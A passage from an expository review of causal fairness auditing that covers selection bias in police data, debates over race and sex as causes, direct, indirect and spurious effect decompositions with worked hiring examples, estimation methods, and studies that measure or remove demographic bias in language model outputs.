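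Controlling for the recorded seriousness of the crime would help in this example. However, Knox and colleagues argue that real records leave out much of what matters, such as how threatened the officer felt. Within the recorded data, such a factor acts like a hidden common cause of race and force, so none of the fairness measures can be computed.

They therefore replace the usual assumption of unbiased stops with weaker ones:

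- Every use of force leads to a record.
- Officers never stop a white civilian whom they would have ignored if that person had belonged to a minority.
- Force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in stops that they would make only of minorities.

Knox and colleagues also assume that encounters with minority and white civilians are comparable when their recorded circumstances are the same. An auditor must also supply a value for the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. Knox and colleagues take this value from earlier research.

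Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reanalysed records from New York City for 2003 to 2013. An analysis that assumes unbiased stops implies that police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias. The corrected estimate is about 56,000. The correction also raises the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that was discriminatory from 10 to 39 percent. A later *Corrigendum* revisits the share of biased stops assumed in their main table, so these figures are best read as approximate. If the assumptions hold, the direction of the correction is more certain than its size. The estimates also leave out any bias in where the police send their patrols.

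### Selection and the missing counterfactuals

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, apply a similar argument to structural models. They take birth sex as the protected attribute because it is close to random in the whole population. Even then, a model fitted to selected people can give the wrong counterfactuals.

Fawkes and colleagues use the law school data as their main example. The usual models imply that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have resembled the women who applied, so each of them would still have gone to college, taken the entrance test and applied. Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe, and point out that most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone there if they had been women.

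The error can also be unfair to the applicants who overcame the greatest obstacles. Suppose a disability halves the time a student can study. A student who applies despite this is probably exceptional, and without the disability would have outperformed most applicants. A model fitted only to applicants would treat this student as equivalent to an average applicant without the disability.

Fawkes and colleagues work out when selection does no harm to models of this kind. Let S = 1 mean that a person is in the data, and let v stand for a woman's recorded characteristics. The condition, which must also hold for men, is

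P(S_x1 = 1 | v, x0) / P(S = 1 | x1) = P(S_x0 = 1 | v, x0) / P(S = 1 | x0)

The selection condition requires that being a man would multiply every woman's chance of being in the data by the same factor. A full census or a random sample satisfies it. Otherwise, the influences on who is included would have to balance exactly, and there is rarely any reason to expect that.

In the Adult data, women appear at slightly less than half the rate of men, so the factor would have to be about 2.1. But the dataset includes everyone in the underlying census records who meets certain rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than 100 dollars. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so being a man could not make her 2.1 times as likely to be included. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that no model of the usual kind gives the right counterfactuals for these data. A program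 that is counterfactually fair according to such a model is only guaranteed to give men and women in the data the same distribution of predictions.

The models they reject assume that sex shares no hidden causes with any other variable. The standard fairness model is broader, because it lets X and Z share hidden causes, so the Adult result does not refute it directly. What matters is which variables the selection depends on:

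- Selection that depends only on X and Z is harmless, as long as the audit is about the people in the data.
- Selection that depends on the mediators acts like a hidden cause of X and W. The direct effect for the x0 group survives, but the other effects are lost.
- Selection that depends on something unrecorded that also influences the decision can destroy every measure.

The Adult dataset includes people based partly on their working hours, which Berarducci and colleagues treated as a mediator in both of their analyses. This selection casts doubt on their estimates of indirect and spurious effects, even if they assigned each column the correct causal role.

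### Judging one decision at a time

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply to the argument about police records. They agree that selection makes some questions unanswerable, but think researchers can still measure discrimination in a later decision.

In Gaebler and colleagues' main example, a police officer decides whether to arrest someone, and a prosecutor then reads the file and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest comes after the officer has perceived the person's race, but before the prosecutor has. An experimenter could in principle change the race stated in the file before the prosecutor reads it, and the resulting change in the charging rate among arrested people would measure the prosecutor's bias. They call this change the second-stage sample average treatment effect.

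To estimate it without an experiment, they assume subset ignorability. This means that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, race as the prosecutor perceives it is unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make under either description. If v stands for those characteristics, the effect among arrested people is

Σ_v [P(charged | Black, v) − P(charged | white, v)] P(v)

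This is the formula for the direct effect, except for its weights. The calculation requires both Black and white cases at every v, and v must include everything other than race that influences the prosecutor. If the prosecutor sees only race, criminal history and the officer's report, an auditor who has all three can measure the effect even when the arrests were discriminatory. Gaebler and colleagues confirm this in a simulation, and show that the estimate is generally biased if the auditor lacks the officer's report.

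The result does not cover bias that has already entered the case file. If officers describe the same behaviour more harshly when the suspect is Black, the direct effect of race is still zero for a prosecutor who treats identical reports identically. Gaebler and colleagues accept this limit because they want to isolate the prosecutor's own contribution, which is also what a disparate treatment claim concerns.

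They also concede that the approach is difficult to apply to police use of force, the case Knox and colleagues studied. The same officer usually makes the stop and decides whether to use force, so it is hard to imagine the officer's perception of the person's race changing between the two decisions. They allow for some exceptions, such as a driver whose licence bears a name that contradicts the officer's first impression of the driver's race.

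Gaebler and colleagues' argument is stronger when a second decision-maker works from a file that the auditor can also read, and a hiring program is the clearest example. Knox and colleagues' argument is stronger when the same person controls who enters the records and what happens next. They show that researchers could identify the average effect of race across all encounters if they also knew, for each set of circumstances, how many minority civilians and how many white civilians the officers encountered, including those they did not stop.

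## Can race or sex be treated as a cause, and what counts as its effect?

An identification proof takes the variables in the graph as given. It can show that a firm's records determine how often the women would get the job if they were men, but not that "if they were men" has a definite meaning. In a structural model, an intervention replaces the function for a variable with a constant, which can be done without explaining what the change would involve for a real person.

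Some statisticians accept only things that an experimenter could in principle change as causes. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation" for this view. Pearl and others reply that a causal question can make sense even if nobody can run the experiment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, describe this dispute but raise a different objection, that causal graphs treat sex as separate from features that partly make up what sex is.

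### Effects or ingredients

An arrow from sex to department implies that the two are distinct, and that the link between them could change while everything else in the graph stayed the same. This assumption is called modularity, and the direct effect depends on it, because the auditor changes sex while holding the department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think modularity fails for social categories because some of the supposed effects of such a category are constitutive: they help make the category what it is.

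Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first consider a graph with arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. Under modularity, an intervention could send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. They find this absurd because Mass is part of what Catholicism is, and they see the Berkeley case the same way. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider such facts part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society.

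They also argue that isolating a direct effect of sex removes the reason for calling that effect discrimination. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but earlobes have no bearing on anyone's place in society. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex is tied to careers, departments and much else. Those ties appear in the graph as indirect effects, which an auditor removes to isolate the direct effect.

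The argument is strongest against counterfactuals that change a whole society, such as how Berkeley would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics. It has less force against the direct effect for one firm's applicants. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can change a single person's features without changing the category, for instance by telling an employer that a particular Catholic skips Mass. Treating one woman's application as a man's likewise leaves the social meaning of sex unchanged. The indirect effect is more vulnerable to the argument, because it depends on the degree she would have taken as a man, and the graph doesn't specify how much of her life would have been different.

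Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would make sense of counterfactual questions about race. They imagine Nora, a Latina applicant whom a college rejects, and ask whether the college would have admitted her if she had not been Latina. Sceptics about race hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary such a category in isolation. The view that race is a biological trait would allow such a change, but they reject that view as scientifically outdated. They add that many possible versions of Nora are not Latina, and that the answer may depend on which one counts as most similar to her.

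Kasirzadeh and Smart treat constructivism rather quickly. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, also reject the idea of race as a fixed essence, but conclude that researchers can split it into elements and study the effects of some of them, for example by exposing people to a racial cue. A structural model also specifies which version of Nora to consider, one who keeps her values for the columns in Z but whose values for those in W may change. Kasirzadeh and Smart can still ask how the modeller knows which columns belong in which group. They propose ten questions for designers to answer before using counterfactuals, rather than a ban. These include what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

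### Race and sex as the decision-maker perceives them

A popular reply is to study the perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that this solves two problems. The first is that nobody can assign a person a race. An experimenter can, however, change what a decision-maker believes about a person's race, as audits do by varying names. The second is that if sex takes effect from birth, almost everything else about a person comes later and may be one of its effects. But if the cause is an employer's perception, the applicant's education was already complete when that cause began, so it can't be an effect of the perception.

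In the standard fairness model, this means redefining X as the sex the firm perceives. Everything in the application predates that perception, so every column goes into Z and there are no mediators. The total effect of X therefore equals its direct effect.

Choosing the starting point also involves a judgement about responsibility. Greiner explains in a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, that the approach works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before the starting point. The law usually excuses employers in this way, so a study of hiring can take applicants' education as given. But we may not want a university to justify spending less on women's sport by pointing to women's lower interest in it, because stereotypes probably shaped that interest. An auditor then couldn't take interest in sport as given.

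Kasirzadeh and Smart object that nobody can define the perception of race without first deciding what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) develop this objection in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. People see a witch casting a spell when the woman has the hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself when she doesn't. The hat and warts change what people think the woman is doing, so the two scenes differ in more than whether people see her as a witch.

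Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race works in a similar way. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two people, one Black and one white, were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location expected for the Black person and surprising for the white one, so matching the files on location makes them differ in how expected that location is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a researcher who chooses which facts to equalise is making a moral choice about which similarities ought to lead to equal treatment.

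They apply this to a study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates. Suppose that police are twice as likely to arrest Black people as white people for the same conduct, so that an earlier arrest is weaker evidence against a Black person. The formula gives a direct effect of zero for a prosecutor who ignores this and treats equal records equally, but an effect in favour of Black arrestees for one who allows for it and charges them less often than white arrestees with the same record. It is not possible to tell from the data which prosecutor is being fair.

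This limits what an auditor may conclude from the direct effect, but the effect can still be computed. The formula does not require people to read a record the same way regardless of the race or sex of the person it describes. In the worked example with a gap of 21.6 points, a degree raises the hiring rate by 50 points for men and 30 for women, and the direct effect includes all of that difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also say that discrimination can be tested empirically, but they want researchers to state and defend the moral assumption behind each test.

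### How much history belongs to the attribute

Another approach extends the attribute back in time, rather than limiting it to the moment when it is perceived. Kusner and colleagues suggested that the protected attributes should normally include their own causes, such as the mother's race. Fawkes and colleagues treat this as a requirement, called ancestral closure, and find it in most published fairness graphs, although Silva denies that the definition of counterfactual fairness requires it.

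Plečko and Bareinboim also read it as a requirement, and they object that an auditor would have to identify and measure every ancestor of the protected attribute. The rule also removes spurious effects by construction. If everything that led to a person's race is part of the attribute, no outside cause is left to connect race with postcode, so any association between them counts as an effect of the attribute.

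The standard fairness model puts a dashed arrow between X and Z, which lets an auditor acknowledge that they are associated without reconstructing the history behind the association. For example, China's one-child policy mainly affected cities and shifted the sex ratio there towards males. Sex and location became associated, although it would be odd to say that either caused the other. Religious segregation similarly links religion to place in some cities.

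The dashed arrow allows for a historical association between the protected attribute and the confounders Z, but it rules out a present effect of the attribute on Z. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, which assumes that the protected attribute does not affect it. If landlords turn away Black tenants today, race affects where people live, and zip code belongs in W. If the association comes only from where earlier generations could live, zip code can reasonably go in Z. Often both are true. An auditor who has each person's childhood and current addresses could put the first in Z and the second in W, but most datasets contain only one address.

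### What a change of group does to the numbers

The direct-effect formula for the women weights each combination of z and w by P(z | x0) P(w | x0, z). By the product rule of probability, this weight equals P(z, w | x0). Writing v for the whole combination turns the formula into

Direct effect = Σ_v P(v | x0) [P(y | x1, v) − P(y | x0, v)]

The direct effect no longer depends on the boundary between Z and W, because moving a column from one group to the other leaves v unchanged. Each woman keeps her own age and degree in this comparison, regardless of how she came to have them.

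The other two effects, spurious and indirect, depend on which columns are placed in W and which in Z. If every column is in W, there are no confounders. The women would then have got the job at the men's actual rate had they been men, P(y_x1 | x0) = P(y | x1), so the spurious effect is zero. If every column is in Z, there are no mediators, so the indirect effect is zero.

In the worked example, age was in Z and the degree was in W. An auditor who thinks that sex influences how late in life people apply might move age into W. One who studies the firm's perception of sex would put both age and the degree in Z. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last two rows show other versions of the direct effect, and the last row assumes that half the applicants are men.

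| Measure | Age in Z, degree in W | Both in W | Both in Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed gap | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Direct effect for women, treatment first | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Indirect effect for women, treatment first | 10.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Spurious effect | 4.0 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Total effect for women | 17.6 | 21.6 | 7.6 |
| Direct effect for women, mediators first | 11.6 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
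| Direct effect averaged over everyone | 8.0 | 7.6 | 10.0 |

The direct effect therefore stays the same however the columns are sorted into confounders and mediators, but only if it leaves a group's actual records unchanged. If the mediators are changed first, the women get new degrees, and the sorting determines which other columns change. The average over everyone weights confounders by their frequency among all applicants but mediators by their frequency among women, so moving a column from one category to the other changes its weights.

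The proof also doesn't cover the case where a column is counted as part of X. If having a certain degree is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society, as the constructivist argument suggests, the auditor has no clear reason to hold it fixed. Comparing the firm's treatment of men and women while holding only age fixed gives an effect of 17.6 points, and holding neither column fixed gives 21.6. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not propose this calculation, and they would probably doubt that any single figure settles the matter. But it shows that deciding which columns are part of the attribute can change the direct effect far more than deciding which are confounders and which are mediators.

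Adding or dropping a column can have a similarly large effect. In the Adult census data, Berarducci and colleagues found a direct effect of sex on low income of about 16 points in one analysis and about −0.5 in another. The two analyses also used different columns, so how the columns were sorted into Z and W is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Moving household relationship from Z to W would probably leave the direct effect in the second analysis small. The deeper question is whether it makes sense to compare a man and a woman with the same household relationship, such as "wife".

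### Leaving the sorting to software

Berarducci and colleagues obtained these results with FairMind, a program they built to automate fairness audits. The user supplies the data and specifies the protected attribute, the outcome, the confounders and the mediators. The program computes the effects with the standard formulas and passes the results to a language model, which writes a report for non-specialists.

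Keeping the arithmetic away from the language model is sensible. When Berarducci and colleagues gave a model the raw records of 395 pupils and asked for a report, it miscalculated the total effect and used almost three times as much text as their method. FairMind prompts the model to use only the variables and figures it receives. This reduces the risk of invented numbers, but it gives the model little basis for questioning how the user sorted the columns. A fluent report could make a doubtful sorting look more authoritative than it is. Berarducci and colleagues themselves classed household relationship as a confounder when they studied sex and as a mediator when they studied race.

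They suggest that a future version could use causal discovery algorithms to separate mediators from confounders. These algorithms can help when some variables are unrelated. But the three sortings in the table above fit the same records perfectly, so no algorithm could choose between them from those records alone.

A language model could instead propose a sorting from general knowledge. The activation-steering framework described earlier already uses a language model to estimate which columns the protected attribute affects. A person would still need to check the proposal, because a model trained on other people's analyses may well repeat their conventions. Using software to calculate the effects for every defensible sorting would be more reliable. Ten disputed columns give 2^10 = 1,024 sortings, which a computer can manage, and the women's direct effect needs to be calculated only once.

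### Which claims survive a dispute over the graph

An auditor in the worked example can say that the firm hires men 21.6 points more often than women, whatever the causal graph. The auditor can also say that the women's hiring rate would rise by 7.6 points if the firm treated them like men with the same ages and degrees. This direct effect is the same however the parties divide the columns between Z and W, and whether X means sex itself or sex as the firm perceives it, but it requires that no hidden factor connects the firm's decisions with the applicants' sex, age or degree. The remaining 14.0 points, which come from differences in age and degrees, depend on the same assumption because they are the gap minus the direct effect.

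The claim that being a woman makes these applicants lose 17.6 points does not hold, because the total effect ranges from 7.6 to 21.6 points across the three sortings. The claim that sex causes 10.0 of the 14.0 points and does not cause the other 4.0 does not hold either. A certificate of individual fairness also depends on the sorting, and may no longer hold if one of the program's inputs moves from Z to W.

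A court may not need to separate indirect from spurious effects, because Plečko and Bareinboim's legal translation treats them alike. If the firm cannot justify using either age or degrees, all 14.0 points count against it under any of the three sortings. If it can justify only one of them, the court has to divide the 14.0 points between the columns, and the parties must again argue about the graph.

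## What is gained by assuming no functional form?

Once the parties agree on a causal graph, the auditor can use formulas for the direct, indirect and spurious effects that hold whether a degree helps everyone equally, only men, or only the young. Many analysts instead fit a linear equation and estimate the effects from its coefficients. This needs less data and gives simpler results, but the estimated direct effect can be zero even when a firm uses sex in every decision.

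### Effects as products of coefficients

Zhang and Bareinboim give a version of their decomposition for linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. The auditor fits three regressions:

- Y on X, Z and W, with coefficients b_X, b_Z and b_W
- W on X and Z, with coefficients c_X and c_Z
- Z on X, with coefficient d_X

If X is 0 for women and 1 for men, the effects are

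Direct effect = b_X

Indirect effect = c_X × b_W

Spurious effect = d_X × (b_Z + c_Z × b_W)

Each product follows a route through the graph. Being a man raises the chance of having a degree by c_X, and a degree raises the chance of getting the job by b_W. Men and women differ in age by d_X, and age affects hiring both directly and through degrees. (The theorem as printed has the coefficient of X on Z in place of d_X, but the proof uses the right one.)

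If equal numbers of men and women apply in the earlier example with the 21.6-point gap, the regressions give b_X = 0.1, b_Z = 0.1 and b_W = 0.4, and the other three coefficients are 0.2. The direct effect is then 10.0 points, the indirect effect 8.0 and the spurious effect 3.6, which add up to 21.6. The general formulas gave 7.6, 10.0 and 4.0 for the women, and 12.4, 6.0 and 3.2 in the men's version. In this example, each regression estimate is exactly halfway between the two corresponding values.

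A linear model also spares the auditor some choices. It assumes that a degree has the same effect on everyone's outcome, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether to change the treatment or the mediators first. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order of the mediators similarly doesn't affect how the indirect effect is divided among them, if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of each other given X and Z.

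### A coefficient of exactly zero

Now suppose the same people apply to a firm with a different hiring rule:

P(y) = 0.3 + 0.1z + 0.3w − 0.2x + 0.4xw

As before, z is 1 for applicants aged 40 or over, w is 1 for those with a degree, and x is 1 for men.

| Applicants | Share of the women | Share of the men | Women's hiring rate | Men's hiring rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40, no degree | 42% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
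| Under 40, degree | 18% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 40 and over, no degree | 20% | 18% | 40% | 20% |
| 40 and over, degree | 20% | 42% | 70% | 90% |

Sex affects how the firm treats every applicant. Being a man lowers an applicant's outcome by 20 points if he has no degree and raises it by 20 points if he has one. But a regression of Y on X, Z and W has only one coefficient for sex. Because half of all applicants have a degree, the gains and losses balance and that coefficient is exactly zero.

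The direct effect for the women is not zero. Only 38 percent of them have a degree, so if the firm treated them as men, their hiring rate would change by 0.38 × 20 − 0.62 × 20 = −4.8 points. Had they been men, 58 percent of them would have a degree. With those degrees, the same change in treatment would raise their hiring rate by 3.2 points.

| Method | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
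| Linear formulas | 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Women, treatment first | −4.8 | 14.0 | 4.8 |
| Women, mediators first | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Men's version | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

Every row adds up to the observed gap of 14.0 points, so checking the sum would not reveal the error. The general formulas still require judgement, because an auditor who reported only −4.8 points would hide effects of −20 and +20. The auditor should report the direct effect separately for applicants with and without a degree.

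Unlike a missing arrow, the linear assumption can be refuted using the records. The fitted line predicts that 22.4 percent of the men under 40 without a degree get the job, but only 10 percent do. An analyst who noticed this could add the product of sex and degree to the regression and recover the right answer. This is easy with one mediator, but with 20 columns there are 190 pairs that might interact, in addition to combinations of three.

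Such interactions occur in real data. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) tested for them in intensive care records from Australia and the United States. In both countries, the direct and indirect effects of race or ethnicity on death interacted (p = 0.02), as did the indirect and spurious effects.

A yes-or-no decision causes trouble even when the causes simply add up. Zhang and Bareinboim simulate a decision-maker who adds up an applicant's points and accepts everyone above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes all three effects, although the number of points for each characteristic stays the same. The reason is that a few extra points alter many decisions when many applicants are near the threshold, and hardly any when nearly everyone passes. At one threshold the gap is 35.2 percentage points, of which 7.5 are direct, 4.6 indirect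 and 23.1 spurious. (Their text gives the last two in the reverse order, but their comparison of policies confirms this one.)

### The economists' pay decomposition

Labour economists have long used a method that avoids the mistake in this example. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published it in 1973 as a way to analyse differences in pay. The analyst fits one regression for women and another for men, then estimates what the women would earn if the men's equation applied to them.

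For the hiring firm, the women's equation is 0.3 + 0.1z + 0.3w and the men's is 0.1 + 0.1z + 0.7w. The women's hiring rate is 45.4 percent and would be 40.6 percent under the men's equation. The men's rate is 59.4 percent. The method therefore attributes 18.8 points of the gap to differences in age and degrees and leaves −4.8 points unexplained.

Under the standard fairness model, the unexplained part is the direct effect for the women, and the explained part is the sum of the indirect and spurious effects. So the economists' method was already estimating one of the causal quantities, but it did not separate the other two. It also has the same ambiguity about the baseline, which economists call the index number problem. An analyst who applies the women's equation to the men gets an unexplained part of +4.8 points.

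Separate regressions for men and women allow sex to interact with every other variable, but each regression is still linear. If a degree helped only applicants under 40, both equations would be wrong. The causal interpretation also still requires the same arrows to be absent from the causal graph. If the data don't include experience, the unexplained part of the pay gap includes whatever men gain from having more experience.

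### Every combination must occur in both groups

The formulas need both sexes in every relevant cell, a condition that statisticians call overlap. In its full version, some δ above zero satisfies

δ < P(x1 | z, w) < 1 − δ

for every combination of z and w. The condition becomes harder to meet as columns are added, because 20 yes-or-no columns already allow more than a million combinations. Part of a linear regression's apparent economy is guesswork about the empty cells.

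Plečko and colleagues checked overlap in their intensive care data by estimating each patient's probability of belonging to each group, given the patient's other characteristics. They removed the 1 percent of patients with probabilities closest to 0 or 1 and repeated the analysis, then trimmed further, up to 5 percent. The estimated effects hardly changed. However, results after trimming describe only the remaining patients, and the people with no counterparts in the other group may be the ones an auditor should worry about most.

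It also helped that they average over the minority patients, who make up under 4 percent of the Australian records. They therefore need only majority patients who resemble the minority patients, and these are easy to find among almost a million majority patients. Averaging over the majority would have required a similar Indigenous patient for every majority patient.

Comparing two groups is also awkward when the attribute has many values. Fifty different ages give 1,225 pairs to compare. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, use derivatives instead, which measure how fast a prediction changes as age rises slightly. Suppose age affects the number of earlier offences, which affects a risk score. The change along that path is the product

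(change in offences per year of age) × (change in score per offence)

This product has the same form as the linear indirect effect, except that both slopes may differ from person to person. Edström and colleagues require it to be zero along each forbidden path for every person. Their method needs smooth functions, so it suits a risk score better than a yes-or-no decision.

### From formulas to estimates

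Suppose the auditor wants the rate at which the women would get the job if the firm treated them as men but they kept their own degrees. In the zero-coefficient example, the true rate is 40.6 percent. The auditor can estimate it in three main ways.

The plug-in method fits a model m(z, w) of the men's hiring rate, predicts a rate for each woman from her age and degree, and averages the predictions. The estimate is only as accurate as the model. The straight-line regression predicts 0.224 + 0.1z + 0.5w for both sexes, which averages 45.4 percent over the women. This equals the women's actual hiring rate, so the estimated direct effect is zero.

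The weighted method needs no model of hiring. It counts some men more than others so that their ages and degrees match the women's. When there are as many men as women overall, each man's weight is the number of women per man among applicants with the same age group and degree status. Men under 40 without a degree get a weight of 42/20 = 2.1, and men of 40 and over with a degree get 20/42 = 0.48. The men's weighted hiring rate is 40.6 percent. Weak overlap makes this method unstable. If women outnumbered men by 99 to 1 in one of these groups, each man in it would count 99 times, and a single hiring decision could change the result substantially.

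The doubly robust method combines the two:

Estimate = average of m(z, w) over the women + weighted average of Y − m(z, w) over the men

The second term uses the model's errors on the men to correct its predictions for the women. In the example, the regression predicts 12.4 points too much for men without degrees and 7.6 points too little for men with degrees. Since 62 percent of the women have no degree, the correction is −0.62 × 12.4 + 0.38 × 7.6 = −4.8 points, which lowers the estimate from 45.4 percent to the correct 40.6. If the hiring model is right but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero in every cell and the estimate is still correct, but it can be wrong if both are wrong.

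This correction makes flexible machine-learning models usable here. Such models smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, and the smoothing biases a plug-in estimate. The bias that remains after the correction is roughly the product of the two models' errors, so it is small even when both errors are moderate. Plečko and colleagues use a correction of this type, called one-step debiasing. Analysts often add cross-fitting, in which they train the models on one part of the data and compute the estimate on another, so that the estimate doesn't rely on predictions for cases the models have memorised.

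An auditor can calculate the margin of error with a formula or the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws rows at random from the table, with repeats, to make a new table of the same size, then reruns the whole estimate on it. It repeats both steps several hundred times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the direct effect in the example would have a margin of about 4 points either way, so the auditor could barely distinguish −4.8 from zero. With 10,000 of each, the margin would be about 1.3 points, though neither margin accounts for possible bias from a hidden cause.

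Narrow margins of error are suspect when the dataset is small. *FairCauseSyn* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) decomposes the difference in deaths between the sexes among 299 heart-failure patients. It reports a gap of −1.2 points with a standard deviation of 5.4, and a direct effect of −4.8 points with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The 5.4 is about what one would expect from so few patients, but the 0.3 is hard to accept as sampling error, because the direct effect compares deaths among the same patients.

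### Pay and intensive care

In the 2018 United States census data that Plečko and Bareinboim analyse, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The direct effect was $9,980, the indirect effect $5,126 and the spurious effect −$1,675. These add up to $13,431, slightly less than the gap. The negative spurious effect means that the women, had they been men, would have earned slightly more than the actual men. The direct effect includes every influence of sex on pay that does not pass through a recorded variable, so some of the $9,980 may not be unequal pay for the same work.

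The intensive care study shows more clearly what a decomposition can add. Plečko and colleagues analysed 1,035,890 patients from 181 Australian hospitals and 38,844 from one hospital in Boston. They compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in Australia, and African-American with white patients in Boston. The table gives the majority's death rate minus the minority's, in percentage points.

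| | Australia | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Spurious effect | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Observed gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The observed gaps have opposite signs in Australia and Boston, but each of the three effects has the same sign in both places. Minority patients were younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They also arrived with worse chronic health and more often as emergencies, which raised the rate. The direct effect was in their favour, meaning that they survived more often than majority patients with the same recorded characteristics.

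Plečko and colleagues found the direct effect mainly among medical admissions, not surgical ones. A single coefficient for race would have obscured this pattern. They suspect that poor access to primary care sends minority patients to intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier. Such patients would be less ill than their records suggest, so the effect need not mean that hospitals favour minority patients.

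The Australian database covers 98 percent of the country's intensive care units, so the researchers could compare admissions with the whole population. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182 percent more likely than others to be admitted for a medical reason, but 14 percent less likely to be admitted for planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age and admission type, higher admission rates were correlated with a larger survival advantage (0.45). This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers had no figures on how common each disease was.

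If they are right, the direct effect comes largely from selection into the data, and flexible functions don't protect against that. So the researchers sensibly built a map of admission rates. In one region of outback Australia, Indigenous people were up to ten times as likely as others to need intensive care.

### Language models as decision-makers

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) looks for places where a language model's representation of the world differs from survey data. The method replaces real people's data with the model's output in stages. The model first predicts only the outcome, then the mediators and the outcome, and finally generates an entire imaginary population. At each stage, the usual formulas give the three effects.

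One survey asks Americans whether they use marijuana every month. The effects below compare white people (x0) with Black or Hispanic people (x1), in percentage points with 95 percent margins.

| | Survey | Gemma 3 27B supplies mediators and outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 4.3 ± 2.9 |
| Indirect effect | 0.2 ± 0.7 | −0.4 ± 1.8 |
| Spurious effect | 1.8 ± 1.0 | 6.7 ± 3.2 |

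In reality, minority respondents used marijuana less than white respondents of the same age, sex, education and income. Google's Gemma model produced the opposite pattern. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B erred in the other direction on diabetes. Minority respondents had a higher risk, with a direct effect of 5.7 points and an indirect effect of 2.7, but in the population Qwen generated, these effects were −1.8 and −6.3. Plečko tested ten models with downloadable weights and found that the biases of models from the same developer were no more alike than chance would predict.

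The first stage is the most secure because the model receives only the columns the auditor gives it. In the later stages, it writes a short story about each person, and a second model extracts the education, income and outcome from the story. The kind of character the first model generates may affect several of these values at once. If the character is a carefree young person who works part-time and smokes, that characterization is a hidden common cause of the mediators and the outcome, and the standard fairness model rules out such causes.

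In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) go on to remove the effects. An analyst who wants fictional job applicants might forbid a direct effect of sex on salary but allow an effect through education. The system adjusts real population data to match, draws a set of characteristics from the adjusted data, and tells the language model to write a story around them. When the researchers removed all three effects, the 95 percent interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 tests across four language models.

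The four models behaved alike, which is less surprising given that each applicant's salary comes from the adjusted data and not from the language model. The adjustment also reintroduces an assumption about functions, namely that each person would keep the same rank in the other group. Each person's altered record depends on this assumption, but the distribution after removing every effect of the attribute does not.

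### Software

Plečko and Bareinboim's faircause, a package for the statistical language R, computes the group measures. FairMind, by Berarducci and colleagues, runs in a web browser. It sorts numerical columns into bands, then works from frequencies in the data. The R package cfid decides whether a counterfactual is identifiable but does not estimate it. Okanović and colleagues and Nagesh and colleagues both adjust data with a method called fairadapt.

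Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* describes a Python package whose code is listed as forthcoming. The package calculates the direct and indirect effects under both orders of change and averages the results. On the Adult data, it divides a 20.3-point gap between men and women into 16.5 direct points and 3.9 indirect points. On the COMPAS data, it finds a 32.6-point gap between Black and white defendants, of which 15.4 points are direct. Both gaps are in predictions from logistic regressions that Mahajan fitted to the data, so the second result does not describe the COMPAS tool itself.

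To save time, the package can also approximate the distributions of the mediators and confounders with mixtures of normal distributions, which reintroduces assumptions about shape during estimation. This cuts the calculation for 50,000 records from about two seconds to less than about half a second. That saving seems too small to justify giving up the main advantage of the formulas.

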